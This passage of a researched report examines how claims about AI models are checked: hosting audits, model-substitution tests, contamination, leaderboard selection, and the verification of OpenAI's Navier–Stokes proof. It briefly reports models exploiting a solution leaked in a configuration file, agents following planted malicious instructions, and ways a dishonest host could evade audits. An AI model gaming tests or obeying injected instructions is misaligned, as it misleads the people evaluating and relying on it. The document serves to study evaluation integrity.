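| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the results matched only about 84% of the time, so the company treats anything above 80% as acceptable. Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot, which is far outside that range.

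The result for vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models, helps explain the invalid calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer first got 218 valid calls from Kimi K2, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. Correcting this and a second formatting fault raised the number to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to unavailable tools, which Moonshot's service blocks with a component that vLLM lacked. Moonshot's 100% therefore depends partly on software outside the weights, and an outsider running the weights alone could honestly get a much lower figure.

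Moonshot competes with the hosts it ranks and uses its own service as the standard, so its ranking needs some outside support. The vLLM engineer's work provides some, and Moonshot has also published its testing program and half of the requests. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says that wrong settings caused many of the poor scores users had reported. Its newer set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares hosts with its own copy of the official weights, so the developer has no part in the comparison.

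### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A host might also save money by secretly compressing the weights or substituting a cheaper model. Asking the model its name is a poor test, because a host can instruct it to give a false one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing the hosted model's answers with those from a trusted copy of the weights.

The tester sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to both and collects about ten answers to each prompt. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). The test statistic is an estimate of the distance between the two sources:

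distance = average similarity within the trusted copy's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 16, and an answer from the copy and an answer from the service match at 11. The distance is 12 + 16 − (2 × 11) = 6. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

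In trials with known changes, including compression and hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven services failed at a stricter 1% threshold, at which chance would produce fewer than one false alarm.

Failing the test does not prove that a host substituted another model. One service from Perplexity was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its answers were unusually alike, which a lower temperature could cause. Distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks, so some services that fail may still work well. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts in the study, and all of Together's services passed. The authors say they did not share the results with Together before publication. They released their software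 so that others can repeat the test.

Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest host could escape detection. If the host used a compressed model for only 20% of requests, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance at detecting it. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Later methods need fewer answers from the service or detect smaller changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from a service among answers from a local copy of the model. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for changes over time by sending services the single letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. This would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's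 prices. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services, 34 of them to open-weight models. A test result may therefore not describe the same service a few months later. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hosting software, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter disclosed these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a small change to the model can change which token it favours, and the tester can see this from the text alone.

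Honest hosts also choose different temperatures and default instructions, which can trigger false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. The tester uses a local copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is, adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look abnormal. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 7% for each of 26 ordinary services. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In the other three, where the substitute was an older version of the same Qwen model, it caught the substitution 42%, 33% and 0% of the time. After the researchers set Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest differences, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

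A host that wants to prove its honesty can make checking easier. In *DiFR* (2025), the host and the tester use the same random seed, so an honest host's tokens should closely match the tester's. This method detects 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Some chips can also certify which software and weights they are running. Cai and colleagues found that certification slowed a busy server by less than 3%, though customers have to trust the chip maker.

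Substitution can also corrupt research. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of AI model access whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 services from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google, but the services that resellers sold under that name answered only about 37% correctly. Papers that relied on such services may have reported results for the wrong model.

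### The Reflection 70B affair

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model. Artificial Analysis ran the published weights and found they did worse than the original Llama. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, replaced the files and gave some testers private access to a version running on a server.

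The private version scored better, but testers could not inspect its weights. Users soon reported signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised within a week of the launch. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, denied using Claude. He later said a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the mathematics scores.

Because the weights were public, outsiders showed within days that the model did not perform as advertised. Establishing whether the cause was a mistake or deception was much harder.

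### Repeating the training

Rerunning the tests on DeepSeek-R1 can confirm its scores, but someone has to follow the training method DeepSeek described to check that it produces such a model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training in January 2025, but withheld the training data and code. The central step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training software reinforces whatever led to correct ones.

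Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 that month to rebuild the missing parts. Its engineers used R1 to write several hundred thousand worked solutions, then trained a seven-billion-weight model on those solutions. The result roughly matched the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This confirmed that R1's answers are good training material but did not test how R1 had learned to produce them.

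Others tried the reinforcement learning itself. A Berkeley project called TinyZero used it to train a small model on a number puzzle for about $30, and the model began to check its own work. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and used DeepSeek's training algorithm. Their model scored 30 on a mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. After the team made several changes of its own, the score rose to 50. The method evidently works, but DeepSeek's description probably left out important details.

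Some of the improvement in the successful attempts with Qwen models may come from abilities that Qwen already had. A team led by University of Washington researchers found that one Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test when rewarded at random, compared with 29 points when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models did not benefit from random rewards. None of the Qwen attempts used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and R1 has 671 billion, so they provide little evidence about what R1 cost to train.

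### What the weights leave out

The published files show a model's design and number of weights, which analysts can use to estimate training compute. Comparing the weights with another model's can also reveal a shared origin. But the files contain no record of the training run or of any earlier runs the developer abandoned.

OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. Anyone can download the model and check its benchmark scores, but no benchmark would show whether the true figure was one million hours or four, what OpenAI paid for the chip time, or whether it used a different chip. The training data is almost as hard to check. If a model recites a long passage word for word, the passage was probably in its training data, but a passage it fails to recite may have been there too.

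## How benchmark comparisons are built and biased

A rerun can confirm that a model earned its published score. Whether that score puts the model level with a rival also depends on which tests, rival models and harness are chosen, which results go into the table, and how they are combined. Anyone with a stake in the answer can influence it through each of these choices without misreporting a number.

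DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example because in spring 2026 several organisations estimated how far it trailed the American frontier, and their estimates ranged from two to eight months.

### What DeepSeek put in its table

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three closed American models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight Chinese ones (Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) on 22 benchmarks. These cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and tool use. None tests computer security, and the report also leaves out ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

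One of the 22 tests is DeepSeek's own. The company took 114 problems from 14 programming contests, had experts write the test cases, and converted the results into a contest rating. V4 Pro got 3206 and GPT-5.4 got 3168, and DeepSeek described this as the first time an open model had matched a closed one at the task. Nobody can repeat the test exactly without DeepSeek's test cases.

DeepSeek could hardly have included GPT-5.5 among the rivals, because OpenAI released it at the same time as V4. DeepSeek had more choice in its tests of Chinese writing, where it picked Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main opponent. V4 Pro won 63% of the comparisons on everyday writing tasks, and Gemini won 34%. On the hardest writing prompts, DeepSeek used Claude Opus 4.5 instead, and V4 Pro lost by 46% to 52%. DeepSeek published both results, but a headline could leave one out.

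DeepSeek also ran V4 Pro in its own harness, and for mathematics it wrote a special prompt asking for a rigorous proof as well as an answer. Such prompts can raise scores considerably. When CAISI tested a later Chinese model, it used the developer's mathematics prompt, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The table also has blank cells, including five of the 22 test scores for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek said that OpenAI's service failed to answer many of its queries on the long-document tests, and that the services for K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were sometimes too busy. That may well be true, but each missing score still removes a comparison that V4 Pro might have lost.

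Some of DeepSeek's choices worked against it. Its table gives V4 Pro's score of 67.9 on the original version of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work and has known faults, although the model scored about 72 on a verified subset. The table also shows V4 Pro losing to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on most of the tests where both models have scores. It beats GPT-5.4 on six tests, ties on one and loses on ten, and it beats Opus 4.6 on eight and loses on 13.

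DeepSeek says its reasoning results show V4 Pro trailing the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, which make V4 Pro look about as capable as the then roughly two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek therefore claimed less for its model than many accounts of the dispute suggest.

### How CAISI turns many scores into one

CAISI combined its own results with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together, so a student who happened to get a hard paper doesn't lose out. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question:

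p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ the model's ability, and δ the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

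CAISI reports ability on a stretched scale where every 200 points triple the odds. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro a score of 800. The difference is 460 points, and 3^(460 ÷ 200) is about 12.5, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has 58%. (In July CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change, which would make the ratio 14. The difference is only rounding.)

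That ratio is far larger than the ratios from most of the benchmark scores. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's 78% and V4 Pro's 44% give a ratio of 4.5. But averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference between two models. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 90% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. With odds 12.5 times better on every task, GPT-5.5 would score 58% on the hard half and 99% on the easy half, for an average of 79%. Those two averages give a ratio of only 3.7.

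To convert points to months, CAISI identified the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points over that time, or 58 a month. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month, so sampling error adds much less uncertainty than the choice of tests.

A single ability score also assumes that a model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at every task. V4 Pro doesn't fit this assumption well, since it does better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at computer security. When models have different strengths, their ranking depends on the mix of tasks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises the wider concern that AI test data often depart from the conditions of human testing. CAISI,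 for example, had 35 models, whereas an examiner may have thousands of students.

Testers rarely run every model on every benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the missing results aren't random, because newer models tend to be more capable. Filling the gaps as though they were random could skew assessments of both the models and the tests.

### The three tests behind the eight months

CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and equal weight to each benchmark within an area. The table shows the resulting weights, assuming only the nine benchmarks in the V4 report count. The fit also used older benchmarks, so the true weights may differ somewhat.

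| Benchmark | Area | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% (imputed) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
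| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by an average of 35 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, and by an average of 4 on the other six tests. Those three tests carry half the weight, because computer security and abstract reasoning have one test each. Together, the three tests account for almost nine-tenths of the weighted difference in percentage points.

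The comparison with Opus 4.6 depends even more on these three tests. Opus leads by 14 to 17 points on each of them, but V4 Pro is slightly ahead on average across the other six. V4 Pro therefore looks about as good as Opus 4.6 on those six, which is also what CAISI concluded from DeepSeek's own scores, but well behind when all nine are counted. Most of the dispute about the eight months is about whether the three tests deserve half the weight.

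The security result is also the least reliable number in the table. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 challenges in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and imputed the 32% score, using the fitted formula to predict its results on the rest. This is reasonable if the challenges it ran were a fair sample, but the score is too low if they were unusually hard in a way the formula missed. CAISI's July report still gives 32%, without the margin of error it gives for V4 Pro's other scores.

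### The case against CAISI, and for it

Brand and Lambert traced the gap to the same three tests and objected to each. CAISI had extrapolated the security score, outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. They also criticized CAISI's simple harness, writing that results on such set-ups suggest models can't yet move an application from one programming language to another. Developers had already used AI to do this for Bun, a widely used programming tool, changing a million lines of code.

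The harness objection is weaker for V4 Pro because DeepSeek's own programming tests also used a bare harness, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. But DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, while CAISI set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-Bench Verified. Text counts toward that budget at 2% each time the model reads it, and new input and output add to the total. A run of 500 steps that reread 50,000 tokens at each step would use the whole budget on rereading alone. V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's, while Opus 4.6 scored 2 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table, so the tighter budget may have hurt V4 Pro more.

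Brand and Lambert both find fault with the benchmarks, but Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

A different objection concerns who CAISI is. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that the centre probably has a political agenda of its own. Its mandate gives some support to that suspicion. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses it.)

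CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, had already made critics wary. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work, and that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

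Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further than the data when he said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in his reply, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat without finding any hidden malicious code.

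In the V4 report, CAISI answers some of these objections. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, gave every model the same harness and token budget, and included two held-out tests. But a tester that fixes its list in advance can still choose subjects where it expects one side to do well. Computer security is a natural subject for an agency concerned with national security, and American models also happened to have a large lead in it.

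CAISI has also published findings that don't suit the Commerce Department, which suggests it isn't simply producing propaganda. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests, reversing its 2025 finding about DeepSeek's costs. In July it said Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released.

### Why the estimates differ

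| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's scores | V4 Pro with similar American models | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro with the best models, on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with best closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models with best American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |
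| CAISI, using its own tests | V4 Pro with similar American models | About 8 months |

Several of these figures can be true at once. Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, from any country, over a few months of 2026. Its seven-month figure compares countries over three years, during which it found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Neither figure is an estimate for V4 Pro, so neither shows that CAISI was wrong about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the real gap was probably larger than DeepSeek admitted.

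Even with a single set of scores, the estimate of how many months a model lags behind its American rivals depends on how one counts. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released that November. An analyst who counts from the release of GPT-5, which K2.6 has caught up with, will report a lag of about eight months. An analyst who counts from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which K2.6 had not yet caught, will report five. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

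Other analysts measure the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but percentages can mislead whoever uses them, because scores bunch together as they approach 100%. A percentage gap can therefore shrink while the leader stays just as many months ahead. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 3 points on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2.

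Definitions cannot explain two of the remaining disagreements. One is whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart in May showed it widening. The Decoder contrasted this with Artificial Analysis's index, in which the gap stayed fairly steady. Brand and Lambert pointed to Epoch AI's index, in which the gap between open and closed models had stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1.

CAISI's later work complicates the trend in its earlier results. In July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months, down from eight. In computer security, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. But CAISI had also changed its tests, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a benchmark on exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The smaller gap may therefore reflect the new tests as much as better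 Chinese models. V4 Pro had one of its worst results on ARC-AGI-2, so an agency trying to make Chinese models look bad would probably have kept that test.

In late 2026, it was still unclear how far Chinese models were behind. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in November of a gap of up to nine months, weeks after China Daily had reported the smallest gap on record.

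The other disagreement is whether V4 Pro is weaker on unfamiliar tasks than its public scores suggest. If it is, DeepSeek may have trained it on the public tests or on very similar material.

### Contamination and how testers look for it

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them before. If a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it remembers all their answers, it will get those right and 60% of the others, so contamination will raise its score from 60% to 68%.

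Repeating a benchmark doesn't show whether it measures the right skill. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a programming benchmark whose results barely change from one run to the next. If its questions came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, the benchmark measures exposure to the site rather than programming skill.

A developer that has its training data can search it for runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI checked GPT-3 this way in 2020, using runs of 13 words. The search misses paraphrases and translations. In 2023, researchers trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4's scores even though its training data passed such a check. Outsiders can seldom run the search because they lack the training data.

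Outsiders can test an open-weight model for signs that it has memorized a benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, a 2023 paper from a Stanford-led team, describes a test based on the order of the questions. A model that has never seen the benchmark should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. The tester calculates the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and recalculates. If the published order is more probable than all of 99 random shuffles, the chance of that happening without contamination is 1 in 100. The method requires the model's probabilities for each token, and it fails if the developer shuffled or reworded the questions before training.

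The most general check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024 Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new set, while the best frontier models showed little or no drop. NIST is applying the same idea in a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme starts with image analysis.

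New questions can also expose a practice sometimes called benchmaxxing, in which a developer trains a model on material that closely resembles a test but doesn't include the test itself. Searching the training data for copied questions would not detect this. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls the practice an industry standard and says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. Z.ai has an unusually direct incentive to do this because its results on public benchmarks move its share price.

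Answers can also leak during the test. CAISI distinguishes this from contaminated training data because it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. A model with internet access may look up the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, the version history of the software a model is repairing can contain the actual fix. In a security benchmark, CAISI found that models had discovered a solution left in a configuration file by mistake.

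CAISI's software tests give the fairest clue about whether DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to public benchmarks, because one test is public and the other is private. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led V4 Pro by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with such tuning, but results between American models also shift from one test to the other. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. The two benchmarks seem to reward different skills, so a model can do worse on PortBench without having trained on the public test.

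The security benchmark cannot settle this either, because it is public and a developer could have trained on it. CAISI's results show that V4 Pro is weaker on three particular tests, two of which developers had little or no chance to see, but they do not show that DeepSeek trained on test questions.

Private tests can expose their questions to some developers and not others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions, but CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. If those companies could read the questions, later versions of their models might benefit. There is no evidence that this happened, and a tester can reduce the risk by making the companies promise not to keep the questions.

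### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A developer can gain from selection even when the questions are always new. LMArena began as a research project at Berkeley and was for several years the best-known public ranking of AI models. Visitors type any question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula like CAISI's, but with a second model in place of the task, so the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their abilities.

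*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these contests. It found that LMArena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The paper's simulation suggested that choosing the best of ten versions could add about 100 points to a score. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small model, and by chance their scores differed by 17 points.

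Access to data was also uneven, which matters because developers can train on the contests' questions and votes. The paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Increasing the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related automated test from 23.5% to 49.9%, the 112% improvement that many news reports quoted.

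LMArena replied that any developer could submit models for private testing and that its policy had been public for a year. It disputed the simulation, arguing that if one version is really better than the others, a developer that picks it deserves the higher score. LMArena also objected that the 112% came from an automated test, not its leaderboard, and that the paper had undercounted the open models on the site.

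After 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, the top scorer would have been rated about 13 points too high by luck. That is enough to gain a few places among closely matched models but far less than 100 points. Recalculating the score from votes cast after the release would also remove this error, so LMArena is probably right that luck adds little in the long run. "The Leaderboard Illusion" makes a stronger point about fairness, because a company that can test 27 versions learns much more about what voters like than a company that tests one. Its authors had a stake too, since several worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

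A more serious problem arises when the version tested is not the version released, as happened with Llama 4. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for the version called Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version whose weights it had published. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that readers could judge the answers, and tested the public version, which came 32nd.

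Meta denied training Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not a neutral witness, because he had by then started a rival company and fallen out with Meta over its direction. But the public version's ranking had already shown that the advertised score belonged to another model. LMArena tightened its rules after the Llama 4 episode but kept private testing.

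## Checking models whose weights are closed

Outsiders could test the public version of Llama 4 because Meta had published its weights. They can't test the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that way because those models are closed. They can still check something a closed model has produced, send the model questions through the company's service, or persuade the company to let them inspect the model directly.

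### Results that anyone can check

Some results require no trust in the person presenting them. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, and the check would be just as reliable if the numbers had come from a company with a financial interest in the result.

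A long proof is harder to check by hand, because one faulty step among thousands can ruin it. Mathematicians can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language with a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Readers have to trust that program, which many people have examined. They also have to check that the final statement means what its author says it means, because Lean will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement.

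Similarly, someone who claims to have found a security flaw can write a program that uses the flaw to break in, and the maintainers can run that program on their own copy of the software.

### What the Navier–Stokes proof settles

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of several famous questions that each carry a $1 million Millennium Prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. As Smithsonian Magazine explained, a single example of a breakdown is enough to answer it. OpenAI's example, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

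OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical form and in Lean, so readers can check it without trusting the company. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check all but guarantees the proof is correct. Readers still need to compare the formal statement with the official problem, which has four versions. OpenAI proved the two in which the flow breaks down. Both allow an outside force, and the proof does not cover a fluid without one.

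The announcement also included claims that Lean cannot check. OpenAI wrote that its agents (copies of a model that work on a task and use tools) found the proof in about 88 hours, and that the successful group had around 10,000 of them. The 88-hour figure fits the dates OpenAI gives. It says the agents started on 1 September and finished on 5 September, and counting back 88 hours from the 5th gives a start on the 1st or early on the 2nd. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) put the launch on 28 August, which is when OpenAI says it started training the model, so Semafor probably mixed up the two events. The consistent dates are only weak support for the figure, because a company that had invented it would have made its dates agree too.

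The 88 hours are also elapsed time, so if 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in about a century of agent time. OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. That estimate is consistent with what the executives said, but it is based on OpenAI's public prices rather than its costs.

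By OpenAI's own account, the agents had a good deal of human help. Its staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. About 100 agents then solved a related problem on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine described the agents as working under the mathematicians' direction. Readers would need to see the prompts to judge whether staff supplied general encouragement or a key idea.

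The dispute over credit is even harder to resolve. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after learning which method the two were using. OpenAI denied this and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It said it had acted on rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

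OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios pointed out that the controversy raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The concession could therefore lose OpenAI customers, which makes it more credible than the denial. Mathematicians can compare the two proofs, which OpenAI says differ significantly. But a researcher can benefit from even a rumour that a problem is within reach. An investigator would need OpenAI's messages and access logs to find out what its staff had heard, and when.

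The proof is also poor evidence of how often the system succeeds. OpenAI tried all the Millennium problems that were still open (six, by Quanta's count) and a few others. It reported solving Navier–Stokes and the Euler problem. One in six would be an unfair estimate of the system's success rate on the prize problems, because OpenAI moved agents off the others early. To measure a success rate, OpenAI would have to choose a list of problems and an effort limit beforehand and publish the failures.

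### Erdős problems and software flaws

A proof checker cannot establish whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

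Checking the solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because the mathematics was sound. GPT-5 had usefully found papers that Bloom had missed, but searching the literature is a different ability from solving an open problem. AI models have since solved Erdős problems that were still open, so the episode doesn't show what they can do now. It does show why a claim of novelty needs a separate check by people who know the field. That check is easy for Navier–Stokes, because so many specialists follow the problem that one of them would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. It is harder for an obscure Erdős problem, which may have had only a few interested readers in decades.

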